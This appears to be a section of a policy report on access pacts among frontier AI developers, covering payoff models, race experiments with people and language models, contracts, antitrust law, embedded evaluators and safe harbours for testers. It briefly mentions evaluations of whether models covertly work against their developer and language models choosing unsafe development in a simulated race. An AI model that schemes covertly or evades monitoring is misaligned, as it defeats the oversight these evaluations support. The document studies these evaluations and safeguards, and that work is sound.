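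Developers can tolerate this inequality more easily if the lead changes hands. Suppose that, compared with having no pact, a developer loses half a point per round while it leads and gains 3 points per round while it follows. At a discount factor of 0.9, a current leader should stay in the pact if it expects to lead in less than about 84% of future rounds. This condition is easy to meet if the lead changes every quarter.

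The calculation assumes that a developer cannot return after leaving. If it could rejoin whenever it fell behind, it would leave every time it took the lead, and its partner would never see its best models. Developers would need a waiting period for anyone who wanted to return.

Two developers of equal overall ability may still reveal different strengths when they give each other access. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics part of Epoch's index at its release but scored 164 on software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 had 167. Cloutier and colleagues point out that coding and similar work by AI agents drove much of Anthropic's revenue growth. An equal exchange of access could therefore put more of Anthropic's income at risk than OpenAI's. Restricting the tests to dangerous abilities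 such as bioweapons knowledge would reduce the imbalance, since neither company makes its money from those abilities.

### How players behaved in a simulated race

Two experiments from 2026 examine how players behave when they are ahead or behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 completed the task. Each participant played a technology company racing against one other. In every round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half.

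| Choices in a round | Points for this player | Points for the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Both Safe | 1 | 1 |
| This player Safe, rival Unsafe | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| This player Unsafe, rival Safe | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| Both Unsafe | 2 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds. From the fifth round on, it had a 20% chance of ending after each one, so nobody knew which round would be the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. But the winner, and only the winner, could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

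Within a round, Unsafe is the better choice whatever the rival does, and two Unsafe players earn more than two Safe ones, so each round is a deadlock rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Individual and joint interests conflict only because the risk of a setback builds up over the race, and only when the maximum risk is above about 13%. The next table compares the expected totals with what people chose after the first round.

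| Maximum setback risk | Each player's total if both always play Safe | Each player's total if both always play Unsafe | Average share of Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 56% |

At 90%, two cautious players could expect almost nine times as much as two reckless ones, yet people still chose Unsafe more than half the time. The prize partly explains this, because against an opponent who always plays Safe, a single Unsafe choice gives a half-step lead that wins 100 points at very little risk.

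The results supported neither of the hypotheses that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no clear difference to players' choices, and a separate test of their appetite for risk did not predict those choices. In exploratory analysis, the rival's last move did. Among players who had just chosen Safe in a roughly level race, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were almost twice as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe.

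The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe next were about a third higher for each step they were behind. This result was barely statistically significant in one model (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction. The evidence for retaliation is stronger, but it is also correlational.

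*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) put language models into the same race. Over the first five rounds, people played Unsafe 56% of the time, while the models ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with Claude Sonnet 5 at 22% and Claude Opus 5 at 33%. Opus 5 almost always chose Unsafe when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high, so it followed the payoffs far more closely than people did.

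Position had no consistent effect on the models. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano played Unsafe in 20% of its decisions when leading and 33% when last. When its instructions described a company with a taste for risk, it played Unsafe more when leading (63%) than when last (50%). Pham and colleagues suspect that playing Unsafe tends to put companies ahead, which would make leaders look reckless even if leading doesn't change their behavior. The same problem could distort the human results.

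It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. In a separate check, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a round changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. Choices also shifted with the wording of the instructions.

These games are only indirect evidence about access pacts. Players could not inspect each other's work, make agreements, or withdraw anything, and only the winner faced the danger. Most participants were young people earning a few pounds online. The human experiment somewhat supports the idea that rivals answer recklessness with recklessness, which is a reason to take false alarms seriously. But its 100-point prize is far larger than the total a player can earn in the rounds. Frontier AI offers a comparable prize only if someone can win permanently, and a seven-week lead is far from that.

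### Pacts among several developers

When one member of a group cheats another, the rest have to decide whether to punish the cheater. Governments in that position have been inconsistent. Many joined Britain's expulsions in 2018, but few went beyond condemning Ecuador's embassy raid in 2024.

With the illustrative payoffs, a developer that the breach did not harm gives up 18 points of future benefit if it permanently cuts off the partner that cheated, but only about 3.4 if it suspends that partner for two rounds. A group that wants its members to act should therefore ask for short suspensions. These can be enough to deter cheating, because a developer with four partners loses about 14 points if all of them suspend it for two rounds. Even with a one-in-four chance of discovery, its expected loss is greater than the 2 points it would gain by cheating one of them.

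Each member would still prefer the others to do the punishing. A company that kept its access to the cheat while its competitors gave theirs up would gain an advantage over them, particularly if the cheat had the best model. The group therefore has to treat a refusal to suspend access as a breach too.

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) argues that because there are so few leading developers, partners are easy to find and violations are observable. The claim about violations is too optimistic for access pacts, because the worst breaches leave almost no trace. The paper is more persuasive about the work each deal requires. Each pair still has to negotiate without revealing secrets before it signs, and then build a way to check compliance, which helps explain why a small industry can have so few deals.

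Word of mouth could spread the punishment with less effort, but it does not remove the need for a long horizon. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) reports simulations in which language-model agents gossiped about one another and decided whom to help. For most models, cooperation rose as the discount factor increased from 0.1 to 0.5 and then 0.99, because agents that gave more weight to the future had more reason to protect their reputations.

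Developers can also free-ride without joining an access agreement. When OpenAI and Anthropic published their test results in 2025, every competitor could read about the weaknesses they had found without letting anyone test its own models. Members could keep such findings to themselves, but then the public would learn less about the products it uses.

That points towards a club in which only developers who open their models see the results. If the members were at a similar level, this would solve much of the exposure problem, because each would have about as much worth stealing as the others. In late 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were close enough for this to be realistic. Keeping the results from outsiders would also give membership some value, so members would have a reason to avoid expulsion.

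The club could not punish companies outside it, since they would have no access to lose. Some of them are close behind. Epoch AI found in 2026 that the best models with downloadable weights trailed the leading models by an average of four months. Members would keep most of that lead if they tested each other's models for two weeks before release, but would lose most of it in a long slowdown. Once an outsider overtook them, their restraint would no longer keep the most advanced models from outpacing safety research.

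A club can also speed up its members' AI development. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* concludes that if cooperation does this and nobody pays for the added danger, the expected damage to everyone rises. Shared testing could increase that damage by helping members fix their models sooner and release them earlier, even if they all kept their promises to each other.

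## Contracts, law and outside evaluators as support for reciprocity

Iran could defy the International Court of Justice because nobody could make it obey. An American developer that defies a judge faces fines and the seizure of its assets. Two developers could therefore write their access pact as a binding contract, as OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly considered in 2026, and ask a court to punish breaches that the loss of access does not deter.

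### What a contract adds to the threat of withdrawal

The basic remedy for a broken contract is damages, which compensate the victim for its loss. With the illustrative payoffs, a developer that keeps the pact while its partner cheats gets S = 0 instead of R = 3, so it could claim 3 points. Since the partner gains only 2 points by cheating, an immediate and certain judgment would remove the incentive to cheat even in the last round, when there is no future access to lose.

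Real judgments are neither immediate nor certain. Let p be the chance of proving a breach after noticing it, n the number of rounds before the cheat pays, and D the damages. Cooperation then requires

T−R ≤ qδ(R−P)/(1−δ) + qpδⁿD.

In the last round, the first term on the right is zero, so damages are the only deterrent. The table assumes quarterly rounds, a δ of 0.9 and damages of 3 points.

| Breach in the last round | q | p | Time to payment | Expected penalty |
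|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host closes accounts, arbitrator decides | 1 | 1 | 6 months | 2.4 |
| Host closes accounts, court decides | 1 | 1 | 2 years | 1.3 |
| Tester trains on saved answers, court decides | 0.25 | 0.5 | 2 years | 0.16 |

Cheating gains 2 points, so only the fast ruling on an open breach is enough to deter it. Interest on the award would offset some of the delay. Deterring the hidden breach would take damages of about 37 points, or twelve times the victim's loss. American courts generally won't enforce damages fixed in advance if they work as a penalty rather than a reasonable estimate of the loss. Federal trade secret law lets a judge add up to twice the ordinary damages for wilful and malicious theft, but that is still far too little to deter a hidden breach.

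The victim also has to put a figure on its loss. A developer that lost three weeks of access to a rival's model can prove the dates, but not which flaws it would have found. If the rival copied answers from the developer's model, the developer would have to show how much those answers contributed to the rival's next product. The partners can avoid part of this problem by agreeing in advance on a reasonable sum for each day of lost access.

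An injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it, does not require the court to put a figure on the harm. A judge could order a host to reopen accounts or a tester to stop using saved answers. Before a trial, though, American judges usually require the claimant to show that it is likely to win and that money could not repair the harm. They are also reluctant to supervise a long technical collaboration between companies that no longer trust each other.

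A lawsuit can also improve detection. Once a case passes its early stages, each side can demand the other's documents, so a developer might see a rival's stored transcripts and training records, which the pact alone would not let it inspect. But the developer needs specific grounds for suspicion to get that far, and hidden copying leaves few. The victim would also have to produce evidence about its own model to prove its loss, though a court can restrict such material to outside lawyers and experts.

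Confidentiality clauses can help before anyone sues. A contract could forbid testers to work on their employer's own models for six months after they finish testing, much like the cool-off periods in OpenAI's protocols for outside assessors. An auditor could find a breach of this clause because an employee's transfer to a model-training team leaves a record, whereas a casual remark to a colleague is almost impossible to detect.

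Duties to delete data and keep secrets can also continue after the pact ends. If the contract requires notice before withdrawal, as OpenAI's agreement with Cursor did, the partners could suspend new access, then use the notice period to finish disputed tests and delete the data they hold.

Some promises are hard to write in terms a judge can apply. "The same model that customers get" is ambiguous if the host changes its product every week and runs it with different instructions for different customers. A host could also open every promised account but slow the testing by answering each technical question a week late. Contracts work best for dates, numbers of accounts and permitted tests. The partners could name a technical arbitrator in advance to settle disputes about the rest, probably faster than a court would.

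### A rival's warning as evidence

Suppose a tester sends the host a letter saying that the host's new model gave usable help with a cyberattack in 12 of 50 attempts. The host releases the model anyway, and a criminal uses it to shut down a hospital. The hospital's lawyers would want that letter. American rules of evidence limit the use of an outsider's letter to prove that what it says is true, but lawyers can often use it to show that the host had been warned.

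A company that knew of a danger is easier to sue for negligence, and in many states conscious disregard of safety can bring punitive damages. In 1981 a California appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages against Ford over a boy burned in a Pinto. Ford's own crash tests had shown that the car's fuel system was vulnerable.

This risk lowers the host's payoff from cooperation, R. A cautious legal department might prefer a pact with shallow tests, or ask testers to report serious findings by telephone. Testers whose own company will receive similar letters might also choose vague wording. In each case, the engineers fixing the model would get less useful information.

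Still, a developer's internal tests create similar records. A jury would probably trust an independent evaluator's report more than a competitor's. A host that fixes the flaw, or writes down a good reason for disagreeing, has evidence that it took care. The letter poses the most risk to a company that plans to release the model without doing either.

Legislators could reduce the disincentive by keeping such warnings out of civil trials. American law already excludes the National Transportation Safety Board's reports on accidents such as plane crashes. A blanket rule would deprive people harmed by a model of evidence, so a narrower rule might protect a host only if it had answered the warning in writing before releasing the model.

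### Testing each other and slowing down together

Antitrust law creates a different problem, because an access pact is an agreement between competitors. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade" (Felstead, 2026, *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*). Courts treat some such agreements, such as price fixing, as automatically illegal, and judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harms.

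Testing a rival's model is very different from agreeing with that rival to slow down, and Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists them as separate forms of cooperation. Developers that test each other's models can still each decide what to release, when, and at what price. In an agreed pause, competitors jointly hold back products, which a court could treat as a restriction of output, one of the main things the Sherman Act forbids. A pause might do more for safety, but it is much harder to defend legally.

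A testing pact can come close to the kind of agreement that antitrust law forbids. If each member needs its partner's approval to release a model, each has a veto over a competing product. Even without a veto, Musk's plan for tests before launch would reveal release dates, and sharing competitively sensitive information is a separate antitrust concern. Members could reduce the risk by each making their own release decisions and letting only safety staff see the results.

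Felstead suggests that fear of regulators may explain why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only public models in 2025. Wanting to protect secrets would explain it just as well. Even so, the threat of a regulatory case can deter a cautious company that would probably win, because the investigation alone would be expensive and embarrassing.

That fear became more concrete on 18 September 2026, when four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, in a federal court in California. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic* allege the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. They do not allege that the safety concerns were fake. They want an injunction and treble damages (three times their actual loss).

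The complaint relies on executives' public statements and press reports, and cites no leaked emails or secret meetings. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had written that certain safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Sam Altman of OpenAI said two days later that his company did not intend to wait for one. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's request as a sign that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's refusal to wait as a sign of intent.

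Several companies publicly supporting the same policy is weak evidence of an agreement, and the suit challenges a slowdown, not mutual testing. The suit may still discourage a testing pact, because the plaintiff used a company's public question about whether cooperation is legal against that company. Lawyers may advise executives to say less, though rivals considering a pact would benefit from hearing each other's intentions.

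The companies also disagree about how much legal help they need. In 2024 Anthropic asked regulators for guidance on what safety coordination is allowed, and Amodei has since gone further with the waiver. Claims Journal reports that OpenAI's Chris Lehane saw no need for one and pointed to airlines as an industry whose companies help each other on safety. OpenAI's view is easier to defend for sharing test results than for agreeing to pause. But if the two companies' lawyers disagree about a contract, the more cautious side decides whether it gets signed.

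The Banks–Schiff bill in Congress proposed an antitrust exemption that would cover much of what testers find. It covered information about cyber and biological threats, loss of control over AI systems, and Chinese attempts to extract data. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg in mid-September that the annual defence bill now included the proposal. At that time, Congress seemed unlikely to pass any AI measure before the end of the year, and President Trump strongly opposed new limits on AI. The exemption also might not cover every part of a pact, because sharing findings is narrower than granting access.

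Developers may already have some protection from antitrust liability. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge qualifying joint research under the rule of reason and can limit damages to the actual loss. Felstead thinks well-drafted safety collaborations could qualify, since the act covers experiments and prototype testing. The act excludes agreements that restrict output, so it suits a testing pact much better than an agreement to pause development.

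Companies can also ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan in advance. That would be slow, but the cautious partner could rely on the department's answer more than on its rival's confidence. General guidance would help more companies at once. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 without replacing them. Felstead wants a new version that covers safety research.

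### Evaluators in place of rivals

A developer can avoid most of these difficulties by admitting an outside evaluator instead of a competitor. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). OpenAI followed on 16 November with four organisations, and the terms vary considerably.

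| Evaluator and host | What it examines | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from AI that speeds up AI research | Anthropic can redact non-public information but cannot veto a report |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developer | Six staff for four months, two public reports |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of training by trial and reward | METR sets priorities within the agreed run |
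| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, nothing published on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Written mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

Publication rights matter most because an evaluator has few other ways to pressure a host. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic cannot block METR's conclusions. Anthropic can remove evidence, but METR may disclose the removal and whether its conclusions depended on what was removed. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

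METR has already used this freedom to disagree with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Anthropic's customers might have dismissed the same criticism from a competitor, which would have had an obvious commercial motive.

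OpenAI's assessors have more restrictions, though the agreements make many of them visible. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work "meta-transparency". Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

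Transluce can ask for more access during its pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce takes no payment, and it will publish what it requested and what OpenAI declined. It can appeal disputes to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted report. The committee is a useful check on OpenAI's managers, but it is still part of the organisation under assessment.

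OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them, a principle it announced in September (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Security researchers commonly give software companies such a delay. It protects users if the finding could help attackers, but a company could use an open-ended delay to block publication, so a good contract needs an end date.

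Several safety researchers thought OpenAI had promised more, since Altman had pledged "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to other employees and that it expected to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

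Under these restrictions, evaluators see less than an employee would, but probably far more than any rival will. That matters because, as Apollo Research argues, many risks depend on the controls around a model, for example on whether a company's monitoring covers every internal use.

Using evaluators with no competing model also prevents the worst breaches by visitors. METR has no product to train on Claude's answers, and no launch to reschedule or price to cut in response to what it learns. Neither developer has to worry about showing the other more than it receives, so a leading developer that would refuse a mutual pact may still admit an evaluator. The two developers also can't quietly agree to pass each other's models, because neither is doing the testing.

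Information can still leak. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a joint exercise in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models. An attacker who broke into such an evaluator could learn about several developers at once. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to public models in March, and in May tried and failed to reach internal data through a part of its systems that it had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information in either case, but it treated both as near-misses and spent more on security.

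An evaluator's larger weakness is that it has nothing to withhold in return. If a host closes METR's accounts, METR has no frontier model to deny the host. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it, and that METR is too small and too socially close to AI companies to be properly independent. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but bank supervisors have legal powers and a bank can't make them leave.

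Gyges is right about authority but goes too far in concluding that METR is no meaningful check. A host that expelled METR after promising access would risk its reputation, since METR could publish what had happened. How much that would hurt the host is unclear, because no such expulsion has happened. A host can also avoid a scandal by letting an agreement expire, narrowing the next one or choosing a friendlier evaluator. Short pilots make this easier, although OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow theirs with a broader assessment in early 2027.

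Reciprocity could indirectly support outside evaluators if two developers promised each other to admit the same one. If the first developer shut the evaluator out, the second could do the same. But the first would then lose only some assurance about its rival's safety, which it may not value much, so this threat would be weaker than the threat of losing its own access to test the rival's models.

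Evaluators could also strengthen a pact between rivals by checking for breaches that would go unseen without inspection, but both developers would have to ask for this explicitly. OpenAI's announced assessments cover how its own models behave and how well it monitors them, not whether it has used a competitor's data.

### When a government interrupts access

Government testers also don't sell competing models, and some can call on public authority, but they bring politics into the arrangement. Britain's government-backed AI Security Institute typically tests frontier models before their public release. After Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share the new models with the institute until American authorities had tested them.

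Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relays the report that traced the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior American official told Politico that the companies were American and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. Neither company had confirmed the account when Kelly's article appeared.

If the report is accurate, access failed even though neither the companies nor the institute gained by cheating. The institute had no rival model to withhold, and punishing the companies would have been a poor response to a decision made in Washington. Access may only have been delayed, but a delay can defeat the purpose of a test meant to take place before release.

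The same thing could happen to a pact between an American developer and a foreign one. The partner would see that its accounts had been closed and might assume the host had broken the agreement, particularly if the government had asked the host to keep quiet. A contract could suspend both sides' obligations when a government intervenes and require the host to announce any such request where the law allows. This would prevent retaliation over a breach that neither developer chose, but it would not restore access. It would also give a dishonest host an excuse, so the partner should be able to ask for written proof.

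### Safe harbours as a form of immunity

Most people who test AI models have no contract with the developer. In 2024 Longpre and colleagues, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, proposed that companies protect these testers with two promises. A company would promise not to sue over good-faith research (a legal safe harbour) and not to close researchers' accounts because of it (a technical safe harbour). Together these are the nearest thing in AI to diplomatic immunity, because they protect researchers from the developer's power to punish them, as immunity protects diplomats from the host state's.

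The legal danger comes partly from the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an American anti-hacking law, and from a section of copyright law that restricts breaking through technical protections. Companies have used the first law against security researchers. Lawsuits are rare, but a company can close an account quickly and easily, and the decision is hard to appeal. A researcher who depends on that account for other work might avoid a sensitive test just to keep it.

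Unlike diplomatic immunity, which depends on the visitor's status, a safe harbour would depend on the researcher's conduct. Researchers would have to obey the law, report flaws responsibly and, if challenged, justify their actions afterwards. This avoids the problem of diplomats who break the law and fly home, but it leaves honest researchers less certain of protection when deciding whether to run a test.

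Someone then has to judge whether the evaluator acted in good faith. In 2024 Meta and Anthropic both reserved "final and sole discretion" to make that judgment about security researchers. A host with that discretion can withdraw protection because it dislikes the findings, so its promise gives evaluators little assurance. Longpre and colleagues wanted independent third parties to help review applications and account suspensions, which would leave less of the decision to the host.

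Reciprocity cannot enforce these promises either. If a developer locks out a graduate student, the student has no access to withdraw in return. Publicity may help. OpenAI widened its safe harbour to cover model safety research after seeing an early draft of the proposal. A statute would be stronger. American judges dismiss cases against diplomats because the law requires it, and a similar law for good-faith testers would protect them even from a developer that had nothing to fear from them.
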